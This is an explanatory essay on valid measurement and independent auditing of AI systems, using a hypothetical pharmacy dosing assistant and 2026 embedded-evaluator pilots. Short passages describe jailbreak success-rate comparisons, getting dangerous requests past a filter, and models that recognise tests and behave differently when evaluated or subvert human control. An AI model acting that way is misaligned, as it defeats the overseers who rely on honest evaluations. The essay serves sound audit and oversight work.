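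Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a published set of 160 requests that were supposed to violate AI companies' usage policies. When the set's creators sent the requests to various models without any tricks, the models complied with between 31% and 52% of them. But some of the requests were not clear violations. One asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues judged that answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, answering seven would be borderline and answering two would be fine. Nobody had stated clearly enough what counted as a violation, so the high rates are weak evidence of how unsafe the models were.

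Medicine has had this problem too. *Medication errors in the Middle East countries*, an older review, found 21 studies of prescribing errors. Eight used the same definition, and the other 13 did not clearly state one. This was one reason the error rates were difficult to compare.

In the pharmacy case, the shortcut would be to show crowdworkers the assistant's answers and ask, "Is this safe?" One worker might fail every answer that doesn't mention a doctor, while another passes anything that sounds confident. If the chain then trained a classifier on their labels and ran it on a million conversations, the results would have the same inconsistency.

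A precise definition can still be a bad one. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues point out that someone could define undesirable behaviour as any response containing the word "hibiscus". Anyone could apply this definition consistently, but it would have nothing to do with safety. The chain might be more tempted to count the answers that omit "ask your pharmacist". That is easy to automate, but the chain could get the count down to zero by adding the phrase to every reply.

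### Amounts, instances and populations

Defining unsafe advice still leaves most of the chain's claim undefined. Chouldechova and colleagues extend the approach to the whole task, which they write as "measure the [amount] of a [concept] in [instances] from a [population]". The amount is the quantity to calculate, such as a rate or an average, and the instances are the individual things to score. All four elements have to be systematised, operationalised and applied, because a test can go wrong at any of them.

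Their example measures the prevalence (the amount) of stereotyping (the concept) in the responses of an imaginary search engine, ChatSearch, to queries (the instances) in typical user interactions (the population). Red-teaming transcripts would give too high an estimate because they come from a different population, adversarial use. They would suit a team that wants to build defences.

Typical use is hard to sample before a product launches. The pharmacy chain could replay questions from another company's chatbot, but Wallach and colleagues explain that this fails for conversations because what users type next depends on what the system has just said. If the other chatbot asked customers their age and the pharmacy's assistant doesn't, the replayed customers will give their age without being asked. Simulated customers are an alternative, but someone has to check that they behave like real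 ones.

The choice of instance can change the labels. "Yes, that's usually true" is harmless by itself but may express a stereotype when read with the question it answers. To label an answer about dosing, the annotator needs the whole conversation, since the customer may have mentioned her pregnancy ten messages earlier. An audit that scores conversations one at a time can't detect some problems. *Validating and Refining Measurements for Generative AI Evaluation Via Stakeholder Engagement* (Nguyen, Garcia-Gathright et al., 2026) describes workshops where participants discussed a system that kept writing love stories about heterosexual couples when users hadn't specified the characters. One participant said that a single such story wasn't erasure of other people, but that it would be if the system still made the same assumption after 100 prompts.

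Amounts are easy to confuse because percentages of different things look alike. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues discuss a study that compared two methods of getting a model to break its rules and reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The study judged the method with the 89% rate on the best of 392 responses to each request, and the other method on a single response. With 392 tries, a method that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues liken the comparison to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one. A larger trial wouldn't make that comparison valid, because the two rates estimate different things.

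The chain's "under 1%" has the same ambiguity. If 1% of answers are unsafe and errors are independent, a customer who asks five questions has a 4.9% chance of getting at least one unsafe answer (1 − 0.99⁵). Both figures are correct, but the claim is about questions, so the auditor should calculate the rate per question.

Chouldechova and colleagues expect evaluators to revise earlier choices when later steps go badly. If the estimates vary too much, the team may change how it samples or rewrite the annotators' instructions. According to *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025), recent studies show that, in practice, people who design evaluations need several rounds to reconcile their idea of a criterion with the scores that come back. In the pharmacy audit, two pharmacists might disagree about an answer that gives a safe adult dose when the customer never said who the medicine was for. The auditor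 would then have to add a rule about missing information and go through all the answers again.

A chain can abuse this freedom by refining its definition repeatedly until a rate of 1.3% falls below 1%. The auditor should therefore keep a record of the old definition, its result, and the reason for the change.

### The pharmacy's 1%

For the audit of the chain's shop website, the auditor makes these choices:

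| Element | Definition | Procedure | Application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | Share of dosing questions that get an unsafe answer | Find the rate for each type of question and weight it by how often customers ask that type | The resulting percentage |
| Concept | Advice that would lead the customer to a harmful or ineffective dose | Written guidelines for experts, with borderline cases | A label for each answer |
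| Instances | One answer, with the conversation before it | A transcript in a fixed format | 1,000 transcripts |
| Population | Dosing questions from the shop's online customers | Collect routine and complex questions separately | 500 questions of each type |

A routine question concerns one product and a healthy adult. A complex question involves something more, such as a child, a pregnancy, an illness or another medicine. Experts read the assistant's answers and judge 2 of the 500 answers to routine questions unsafe (0.4%), and 30 of the 500 answers to complex questions (6%).

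Together that makes 32 unsafe answers to 1,000 questions, or 3.2%. The chain's claim appears to be false by a wide margin. But the auditor chose to make half the questions complex, and the shop's customers ask far fewer of those. In the shop, 95% of dosing questions are routine, so the auditor weights the two rates accordingly:

0.95 × 0.4% + 0.05 × 6% = 0.38% + 0.30% = 0.68%

On this estimate, the claim is true for the shop. Suppose the chain now wants to offer the same assistant in a clinic, where only 60% of dosing questions are routine:

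0.60 × 0.4% + 0.40 × 6% = 0.24% + 2.40% = 2.64%

The claim is false for the clinic, even though the assistant and all the labels are unchanged. Out of 10,000 dosing questions, the shop's customers would get 68 unsafe answers and the clinic's patients would get 264.

The chain therefore has to name the population in its claim, as in "under 1% of dosing questions from customers of our shop website". It could also state that the rate stays below 1% as long as complex questions make up less than about 10.7% of the total (0.4% + 0.107 × 5.6% ≈ 1%). If the chain starts advertising the assistant to people who care for elderly relatives, the share of complex questions could pass that threshold even if the software doesn't change. A customer with a complex question faces a 6% risk in either place, so the chain should publish that figure next to the average.

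The audit tests many complex questions, even though the shop gets few, because the assistant does worst on them. They make up a twentieth of the shop's questions but account for 30 of every 68 unsafe answers. An ordinary random sample of 1,000 shop questions would contain only about 50 complex ones, and the experts could expect to find about three unsafe answers among them, which is too few to judge reliably how the assistant handles such questions.

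For the reweighting to work, the auditor has to sort the shop's real questions into routine and complex by the same rule as the test questions. Otherwise, the 95% refers to different categories. The test questions of each type also have to resemble the real ones. If a pharmacist wrote the complex questions to be tricky, 6% is probably too high for ordinary customers. If nobody tested questions in poor English, reweighting can't account for them. All the percentages also have a margin of error, which matters especially for a rate based on two unsafe answers.

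### What the framework leaves open

The framework doesn't help people decide what to measure, as Chouldechova and colleagues admit. An auditor could follow it flawlessly to find the share of answers with spelling mistakes. It also offers no guidance on methods or decisions. An auditor learns from it that the population needs a sampling design, but not which design to use or how many pharmacists should read each answer.

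The framework also doesn't help with interpreting the result. The arithmetic doesn't show that 1% is the right limit. If the shop gets 10,000 dosing questions a week, a rate of 0.68% means 68 unsafe answers. Whether the chain should accept that depends on how harmful those answers are, because the rate counts advice to take a second tablet slightly early the same as advice that would give a baby an overdose. It also depends on how many customers would ask a pharmacist if they didn't have the assistant, and how many would guess.

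Wallach and colleagues also caution that better measurement doesn't automatically produce better policy, and that their framework will often reveal how far an evaluation falls short of its designers' hopes. Some people object that they already think about their assumptions and don't need the "rigmarole". Wallach and colleagues reply that the framework shouldn't be much extra work for those people, and that writing the assumptions down lets others check them. Auditors have good reason to write theirs down, because their readers have no other way to find out what "unsafe" meant.

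### Who should settle the definition

A small change in the definition of "unsafe" can change whether the claim in the pharmacy case is true. Suppose two more of the routine answers were unsafe under a stricter definition, for a total of four in 500. The routine rate would rise to 0.8% and the shop's overall rate to 1.06% (0.95 × 0.8% + 0.05 × 6%), making the claim false. Microsoft's *Measurement is the key to helping keep AI on track* describes how the company defines a risk, measures it and uses the results to help leaders decide whether a system is ready to release. Whoever writes the definition therefore has some power over the release, so a company that wants a particular answer shouldn't write it alone.

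*Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) finds limited guidance on which stakeholders to involve in systematisation and on how detailed the result should be.

Nguyen and colleagues tried involving the public by holding six workshops in New York, where they asked 23 people to test an expert definition of erasure. The definition was roughly speech that disempowers social groups by ignoring or denying their differences. The participants mostly agreed with the experts, but noted that the definition didn't cover failing to credit a group for its cultural contributions. They also questioned where the experts had drawn some boundaries. They thought a women-only event was exclusion but not erasure, unless the organisers also denied that trans women were women.

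The workshops also showed the limits of public input. Participants didn't think of several of the experts' categories on their own, though they accepted them when they saw them. People who were shown the finished definition tended to say it looked reasonable, so Nguyen and colleagues recommend asking people for their own ideas first. The group leaned politically liberal, and the researchers didn't test whether the changes would improve any measurements.

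Members of the same community also disagree. Johnson and colleagues' participants split over 33% of the images in their workshops, including whether a guide cane with red reflective tape was an appropriate picture. The researchers left such contested criteria out of the checklists, and acknowledge that this was a value judgement. That is reasonable for pictures of canes, but dangerous for medicines. If pharmacists disagree about whether the assistant must ask about kidney disease before it recommends a dose, dropping the criterion lowers the reported rate without making anyone safer.

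Having a model write the definition is attractive because doing it properly takes a lot of expert time, which is one reason evaluators skip it. In *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's o3 draft structured definitions of hate-based rhetoric and digital empathy, using a single prompt in one version and a team of simulated experts in another. Two experts, both co-authors, compared the drafts with definitions that the researchers had extracted from earlier papers. Just reviewing the three versions for one concept took each expert about 15 hours.

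The AI drafts were often more detailed than the extracted definitions, but they were internally inconsistent. One listed protected characteristics and then left some of them out of the categories that annotators would use. For hate-based rhetoric, all three versions scored 1 out of 5 for clarity, including the one from human work. The model, o3, is now old, and a current one would probably do better. Still, Agarwal and colleagues did not test whether the drafts led to better labels, and they present them as starting points for people to refine. Johnson and colleagues found a worse kind of error when they had GPT-4o write checklists. Its checklist for a braille notetaker, a device for blind people, required a display for visual feedback.

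For the pharmacy, a model could draft the definition, but independent pharmacists should make the final decision on which doses are harmful. Customers know better than the pharmacists how they would act on an answer. A pharmacist who reads "two paracetamol tablets every four hours" may assume that the customer will check the daily limit on the packet, but a customer who doesn't could take twelve tablets in a day. The auditor should settle the definition before anyone sees the results and, where the pharmacists still disagree, report the rate under both readings. If those rates are 0.68% and 1.06%, the chain can't simply advertise "under 1%".

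## Securing access, time and independence for the auditor

To estimate that 0.68% of the shop assistant's answers are unsafe, the auditor needed two error rates and the share of real customers' questions that are routine. Anyone could estimate the error rates by typing enough questions into the website, but the share comes from the chain's conversation logs. Without it, the auditor knows only that the overall rate is probably between 0.4% and 6%, and cannot tell whether it is under 1%. The auditor therefore depends on the chain for the share, and the chain has a reason to want a particular result.

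### What each kind of access allows

With query access, an auditor can send the system messages and read its replies, as any customer can. A single reply can prove that a failure happens, such as one recommending ibuprofen to a woman who is eight months pregnant. Queries are much worse for explaining a failure or ruling one out, because the auditor sees only the replies to questions that someone thought to ask.

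Casper, Ezell and colleagues made the best-known case against relying on queries alone in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), at a time when auditors of the leading models could usually only query them. They argued that a model's replies are a poor basis for predicting how it will behave on new inputs, that auditors with only query access can't study a system's parts separately, and that the results can mislead. They wanted auditors to have "white-box" access to the model's inner workings and "outside-the-box" access to information about how the company built and deployed the system, such as its code, data, documentation and internal test results.

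To tell how much of the pharmacy assistant's safety comes from its filter and how much from the model, the auditor needs a version with the filter off. Suppose testers send the assistant dangerous requests, and 2% get a dangerous answer. The filter might let through 10% of the requests, with the model answering 20% of those dangerously, or it might let through 40%, with the model answering 5% of those dangerously. If customers find a wording that always gets past the filter, the assistant will give dangerous answers to 20% of these requests in the first case and 5% in the second.

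To examine a model's inner workings, an auditor needs its weights (the numbers it learned in training) or at least a way to run experiments on them. With the weights, the auditor can calculate how a small change to the input would change the reply, and use that to search for inputs that cause bad behaviour. A tester who can only send queries has to search by trial and error. The auditor can also train the model a little further to see whether an ability that the developer suppressed comes back. If it does, the developer can no longer claim that the model lacks the ability, only that it refuses to use it.

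Training records can show whether the test questions were in the training data, in which case a high score may only reflect memory. Deployment records contain the mix of questions users actually ask, the complaints and the dates of changes to the system. Staff can explain what the records leave out. "They tell you what you're missing," Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR. For example, the pharmacist who wrote the assistant's instructions might mention that new product warnings take a week to reach it.

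Computing power and time limit what an auditor can do. An auditor who can't do long runs at high effort may underestimate what a model can do, and two days of testing without finding a failure is weak evidence of safety. Expert labour also takes time. If two pharmacists each spend three minutes on each of the 1,000 test answers, they need 100 hours between them.

### What has changed since 2024

In March 2024, *Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation*, from the US government agency NTIA, noted that outsiders could do some evaluations without a company's help but would sometimes need access to its systems. Companies decided whether to grant that access. In September 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* described evaluations as voluntary, uneven in quality and hard to take part in for evaluators who had no existing relationship with a company.

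Evaluations remain mostly voluntary, but some outside evaluators now have far more access. In February and March 2026, the evaluation group METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the risk from AI agents that the companies use internally. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies made no redactions that mattered to its conclusions, other than those it notes.

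Casper and colleagues were largely concerned with what auditors could learn about a model, but evaluators now also want to examine the company, at stages long before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing the final version of a model is not enough. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally. Many risks depend on the company's procedures and controls, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where the model runs. And a model may recognise a test and behave differently. Apollo, which tests models for covert misbehaviour, argues that testing a final version could not have caught the cause of July's Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

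Models that recognise tests also strengthen the older case for white-box access. Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that a model capable of both deception and recognising tests could look harmless in an evaluation and act differently in use. More queries won't necessarily help, since the model may recognise those as well. Access to internals at least gives the auditor something else to examine. Apollo is among the groups that would gain from deeper access, but all three reasons are sound and don't depend on trusting Apollo.

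### Frontier AI Auditing and its assurance levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) is the most detailed plan for such audits. It proposes that independent experts verify leading developers' claims about safety and security, and evaluate their systems and practices against the companies' own policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice. "Frontier" here means general-purpose AI no more than a year behind the state of the art.

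The audits would cover four categories of risk:

- deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks
- unintended behaviour, including ordinary unreliability that harms a user
- information security, such as theft of a model or of user data
- harms that emerge from social use, such as addiction to AI or encouragement of self-harm

The auditor would examine the whole company, including its software, computing hardware, governance and the AI it uses only internally. Brundage and colleagues want to prevent what they call abstraction errors, in which someone checks one component and draws a conclusion about the whole. For example, it would be an abstraction error to call the pharmacy's assistant safe because its underlying model did well on medical exams.

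They also propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on trust.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1, which corresponds to the best current practice, as the starting point for all frontier AI. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of a particular system.

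AAL-2 requires more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader assessment of risks across the company. Its proponents want the most advanced developers to reach it soon.

AAL-3 and AAL-4 would require auditors to take even less for granted and to assess all relevant systems, processes and risks. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Neither level is technically or organisationally feasible yet, and the proposal includes research to make them so. For now, a clean audit of a frontier developer can't rule out such deception.

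At the pharmacy, each step up in access would similarly leave the auditor with one less thing to take on trust. The chain could email the auditor 1,000 conversations and promise that it chose them at random. It would be better for the auditor to draw the sample from the database. It would be better still if the auditor also checked that the database contains every conversation, by having some conversations as an anonymous customer and looking for them afterwards.

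Brundage and colleagues want the depth of access to confidential material to match the scope of the audit and the level of assurance. They suggest that only part of the audit team see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. An AI system could also summarise or analyse material that the company can't share directly, although the auditor would then have to trust that system too. The public could get a summary or a redacted version, while the company's board, its executives and in some cases regulators get the full report. Such access has precedents, since companies already show secrets to financial auditors, potential buyers and the security testers they hire to break into their networks.

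Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that would do this auditing or benefit from it, including METR, Apollo, Transluce and an insurance-related firm, so they could be expected to favour more of it. But they admit that the upper half of their scale is out of reach, which does little to promote auditing.

### The September promises and the Forum's conditions

Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" on September 12, 2026, the same day Amodei made his proposal. Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also posted in support of embedding outsiders.

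Six days later, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed an open letter welcoming the idea. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five conditions:

1. Evaluators are meaningfully independent, keep full editorial control, and disclose and mitigate conflicts of interest. At a minimum, AI companies don't own or govern them, have no other significant business with them, and make no payment that depends on what they find.
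2. Companies bring in several organisations with deep expertise in different risks. They encourage evaluators to share where their conclusions differ from each other's and from those of the company's staff.
3. Evaluators are open about their methods, findings, access and terms. Companies keep non-disclosure agreements narrow and let evaluators talk promptly and freely to the board. Evaluators can publish their findings and evidence after a time-limited redaction process, which may protect only critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security and public safety.
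4. Companies don't retaliate against evaluators for reasonable methods, for discovering information or for unflattering conclusions. This includes protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that evaluators can count on even after a bad report.
5. Evaluators get the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties. They can use the systems, data, tools and rooms that senior staff use for similar risk assessments, and can talk candidly to relevant staff one to one.

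The signatories want embedded evaluation to complement public transparency and access for other researchers, and warn against treating it as a replacement.

OpenAI published its own expectations soon afterwards. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes four areas to test and seven principles, one of which gives the company time to fix problems before publication. This delay clearly makes sense for a security hole, but less so for a finding that the company's safety argument is weak, since readers need to know that while the company is still relying on the argument.

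### What the companies have delivered

The deepest assessment published so far began before the promises, when METR staff started work at Anthropic on August 12. They stayed until October 29, studying how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks and drew on around fifteen staff interviews and internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

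OpenAI's scheme followed on November 16. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms at length, which makes them the easiest to compare with the Forum's conditions.

From early December, Transluce's staff have six weeks with a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' unedited reasoning, selected alignment tests, and many transcripts from earlier training and testing. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce says this is not comparable to employee-like access, so the pilot does not meet the Forum's fifth condition.

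The arrangement does better on the other points. Four organisations are looking at different risks. Transluce takes no money, keeps editorial control and will report which access requests OpenAI turned down. It can also take disputes to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will get the unredacted findings. However, the agreement bars Transluce from publishing results about internal-only models, even though risks inside the company are a main reason for embedding evaluators. Transluce's published terms also include no protection against retaliation.

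Apollo Research negotiated a longer pilot, in which six people work inside OpenAI for four months. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) says they are bound by "scoped rules of access". They are to assess whether training encourages models to subvert human control, whether tests can provoke such behavior, whether it has happened inside the company and whether monitoring would catch it. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx told NPR that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI responds that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

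METR's part seems more flexible. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description, in which METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far and set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies the internals of models, will mainly report to OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He is glad that the programme exists and that OpenAI picked good evaluators, but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's pledge.

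By December 4, the Apollo pilot was in dispute. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale said Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive result. OpenAI calls the complaint a mischaracterisation, according to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026). Outsiders can't yet tell who is right. If Meinke is right, Apollo has little chance of determining whether models have tried to subvert control during internal use, because that question isn't about training.

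### Who pays, who chooses and who edits

When a company pays for its own audit, the auditor has a reason to please it. METR and Transluce avoid this by working unpaid, but few auditors could do that for every business with a chatbot. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Meanwhile, they want auditors to disclose financial relationships and contracts to have standard terms, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. A fee that doesn't depend on the findings solves part of the problem, though the auditor may still hope to be hired again.

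An evaluator can depend on a company without taking its money. If it needs the company's models to do its work, it may fear losing access to them by speaking out. In a comment on the essay *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, one reader considers this fear a much better criticism of evaluators than their personal ties to AI companies. The reader argues that it is hard to avoid people moving between companies and their overseers when expertise is so rare.

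Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people moving between AI companies and auditors, in either direction. These would make auditors more independent but sideline some of the few people who know how these systems work. They also propose a body to oversee auditors, modelled on the one that oversees financial auditors in the United States. To relieve the shortage of experienced people, they would let auditors subcontract and form consortia, and would have auditors accredited in particular specialities, but these measures won't produce many experienced people by next year.

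Companies also have a say in who does the audit. Transluce needs OpenAI's approval for each employee, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. A company has good reason to check anyone who will handle its unreleased models, but it could use the same check to keep out a critic, so auditors should insist on written reasons for any rejection.

The hardest arguments are about what an auditor may publish. Apollo's agreement, as Mowshowitz quotes it, lets OpenAI request redactions of confidential information, but OpenAI can't request them simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also means that a worried engineer's account may never become public, although Apollo can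 disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

Secrecy can also serve safety. Anthropic said it redacted METR's report to remove information that could speed up other AI developers, and a faster race is among METR's concerns. Evaluators can take their own precautions to reduce the risk of leaks. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public information to material that only certain people inside METR may see.

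These are good reasons for a company to control where an auditor works, who sees the secrets and which technical details are published, but not to control the method or the conclusion. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people. This could happen even with an honest auditor if the company picks the question, the staff and the publishable evidence.

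### Is access evidence?

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states its thesis in the title and discusses how to make the results of the promised access useful. METR's work at Anthropic is a good test of that thesis because METR had about as much access as any outsider has reported.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but Bot Mutiny reports that METR wouldn't be surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main calculation, from Anthropic's version of Epoch's capabilities index, gave 1.9 times, and other reasonable analyses gave between 1.1 and 2.9. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers were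 very uncertain too. Brookings is right on this point, since METR's access to Anthropic didn't settle how to measure the speed of research.

Still, access let METR test Anthropic's conclusions instead of just repeating them. In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's argument that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR, which had seen non-public material, found that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support its conclusion. After seeing the private version of the next report, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An outsider with only the public text might have spotted gaps in the reasoning, but couldn't have checked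 the reasoning against the private data.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative but left METR free to share its highest-level conclusions. The public therefore has to rely mostly on METR's word. Readers have some reason to trust it because METR took no payment and could disclose that the redactions mattered. They would have less reason to trust the same statements from a contractor hoping for more work from Anthropic. When readers can't see the evidence, their trust has to rest partly on the auditor's independence.

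Suppose the pharmacy chain gives the auditor a login to 200,000 conversations, and the auditor browses for a week and finds 30 unsafe answers. This reveals almost nothing about the rate of unsafe answers, because nobody knows how many answers the auditor read or how they chose them. To estimate the rate, the auditor needs a definition of "unsafe", a random sample and qualified people to label it. But the auditor also needs the logs to find out how many real customers ask complex questions, which even carefully written test questions can't show. Some evidence is impossible to get without access, so a company can't use the slogan "access isn't evidence" as an excuse to withhold the logs.

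### What the pharmacy auditor should ask for

The auditor should start from the chain's claim and ask for whatever could show it to be false.

| Request | From | What the auditor can then conclude |
|---|---|---|
| A test account identical to the live assistant | Chain | How often each type of question gets an unsafe answer |
| The same assistant with the filter off | Chain | What happens when a dangerous request gets past the filter |
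| The instructions, product data, filter rules and effort setting | Chain | Which part caused a failure |
| Three months of conversations, with names removed | Chain | Whether 95% of dosing questions really are routine, and whether the test questions resemble real ones |
| Complaints and a dated list of changes | Chain | Whether customers report problems that the test missed, and which version they were using |
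| The exact model version, notice of updates and any internal tests on medical advice | Developer | Whether the tested model is the one in use, and where it is known to be weak |
| Private interviews with the pharmacist who wrote the instructions and with support staff | Chain | Which known problems never reached the records |
| At least 100 hours of independent pharmacists' time, and the cost of running the tests | Chain, in a fixed fee | Whether the answers are unsafe by the agreed definition |

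The list doesn't include the model's weights. The chain doesn't have them, and the claim is about what customers get, which the auditor can measure from the replies. If the auditor suspects that the assistant is more careful with questions that sound like a test, they can first try real customers' questions with the details changed, which takes less work than studying the model's internals.

The logs are the most sensitive item because they contain details of people's illnesses and pregnancies. The auditor could read them on the chain's premises and take away only counts and anonymised examples. But the auditor should choose which conversations to sample, since the chain can leave out its worst week if it makes the selection.

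The contract should settle the rest before testing begins. The chain should pay the same fee whatever the result, and may correct factual errors but not change the conclusion. It may remove customers' details and instructions for getting past the filter, and the auditor may publish everything else, including a note of what the chain refused to provide. If the chain refuses to provide the logs, the auditor shouldn't use the chain's own figure of 95% for the share of routine questions to report an overall rate of 0.68%. The auditor should instead report 0.4% for routine questions and 6% for complex ones, and give no verdict on the claim.

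## Checking that the test measures the concept

Before trusting the 0.68%, the auditor has to check that the test measured unsafe dosing advice. The 500 complex questions might leave out children's medicines, or the pharmacists might mark an answer down because it sounds curt. Either fault would make the conclusion unreliable even though the arithmetic is correct.

### Starting from the claim

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) begins this check with the claim someone wants to make. It follows Cronbach and Meehl, who called it naive to ask whether a test is valid, because a test can support many inferences and only some of them may be sound.

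The auditor first determines whether the claim is about something people can measure directly, such as accuracy on the questions in a particular algebra textbook. Salaudeen and colleagues call this a criterion. The claim may instead be about a concept that people can only infer, such as mathematical reasoning. The auditor then compares the claim with what the testers measured. The wider the gap between the two, the more evidence the claim needs.

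Solving problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad is reasonable evidence that a model can also solve textbook problems in linear algebra, because both use similar techniques. It is much weaker evidence that the model reasons about mathematics like a human expert, because that also requires common sense and adaptability.

Wallach and colleagues build a test from a concept. Salaudeen and colleagues also want to help people who have a score from a test that somebody else designed, such as the pharmacy's auditor, who has the developer's exam score. Such a test may measure "reasoning" badly and still support a narrower claim.

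### Five forms of validity

| Form | The auditor's question | Evidence that answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the test cover everything relevant to the claim, and nothing irrelevant? | Experts compare the questions with a list of the topics in the claim |
| Criterion | Does the score agree with a trusted measure, or predict a later outcome? | Correlation with that measure, or a follow-up of what happened |
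| Construct | Does the score reflect the intended concept and not something else? | The pattern of answers, and comparisons with other tests |
| External | Does the result hold for other users, settings and times? | Repeat tests under different conditions |
| Consequential | What happens when people act on the score? | Records of the effects, including gaming and unfair treatment of some groups |

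A French exam can illustrate the three parts of construct validity. Structural validity means that the answers group together as the concept implies, so answers to listening questions should correlate more strongly with each other than with answers to grammar questions. Convergent validity means that candidates who do well on the exam also do well on other French exams. Discriminant validity means that the marks don't correlate strongly with something unrelated, such as typing speed.

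Unlike Messick, Salaudeen and colleagues keep the five forms apart, because a test can be useful for prediction even when nobody agrees which concept it measures. They say an auditor must always consider all five forms, but that some need little work when the claim is narrow. For example, if the claim is about exactly what the testers measured, criterion and construct validity hold almost automatically.

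### One score, three claims

The main case study in *Measurement to Meaning* is GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Suppose a model answers 90% of them correctly.

The narrowest claim is that the model can accurately answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in those three subjects. The auditor mainly has to check content and external validity. Experts wrote the questions, and other experts did much better on them than non-experts, which suggests the questions require specialised knowledge. But the choice of experts may have given some subfields too much weight, and the benchmark's creators didn't compare the results with other multiple-choice science tests. An auditor could sort the questions by subfield to look for gaps, then test the model on questions in a different format.

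If someone makes the broader claim that the model can answer graduate-level science questions in general, the auditor also needs evidence of criterion validity. The experts' scores are a useful comparison, but the GPQA paper gives no evidence that a higher score predicts better results on real graduate exams or in later scientific work.

The broadest claim, that the model has a general ability to reason, needs all five forms of validity, and construct validity is the hardest to show. The auditor would have to establish that the model isn't just recalling facts, that its score correlates with other measures of reasoning, and that science questions cover enough of what reasoning involves. Salaudeen and colleagues find that the original GPQA paper establishes none of this, though they didn't look for evidence in later studies.

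The 90% is the same in all three cases. Stanford HAI notes that Anthropic has described Claude as having "graduate-level reasoning capabilities", which is closer to the widest claim than the narrowest.

Drawing conclusions about medical diagnosis from GPQA also requires showing how scientific reasoning relates to medical reasoning. Psychologists describe such links with a nomological network, a map of how concepts relate to each other and to what people can observe. Salaudeen and colleagues say that AI evaluation still lacks such maps. Without one, or direct evidence that exam scores predict safe advice, the pharmacy chain could only guess from the developer's exam score whether the advice would be safe.

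### The five questions at the pharmacy

Once everyone accepts the systematised concept of "unsafe", pharmacists can measure the rate in the chain's claim fairly directly, so content validity and external validity matter most.

To check content, the auditor compares the test questions with the topics in the logs. Suppose a fifth of the shop's complex questions concern children's syrups and the test has none. The overall error rate reaches 1% when the rate for complex questions reaches 12.4% (0.38% + 0.05 × 12.4% = 1%). If the rate for the other complex questions stays at 6%, the assistant would have to get 38% of the syrup questions wrong to reach 12.4%. This seems unlikely, but the auditor should test some syrup questions anyway, because a parent would want to know if the error rate for them were even 20%.

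To check external validity, the auditor can run a few hundred real questions from the logs and see whether the error rates match those on the test questions. Repeating this a month later would show whether the result lasts.

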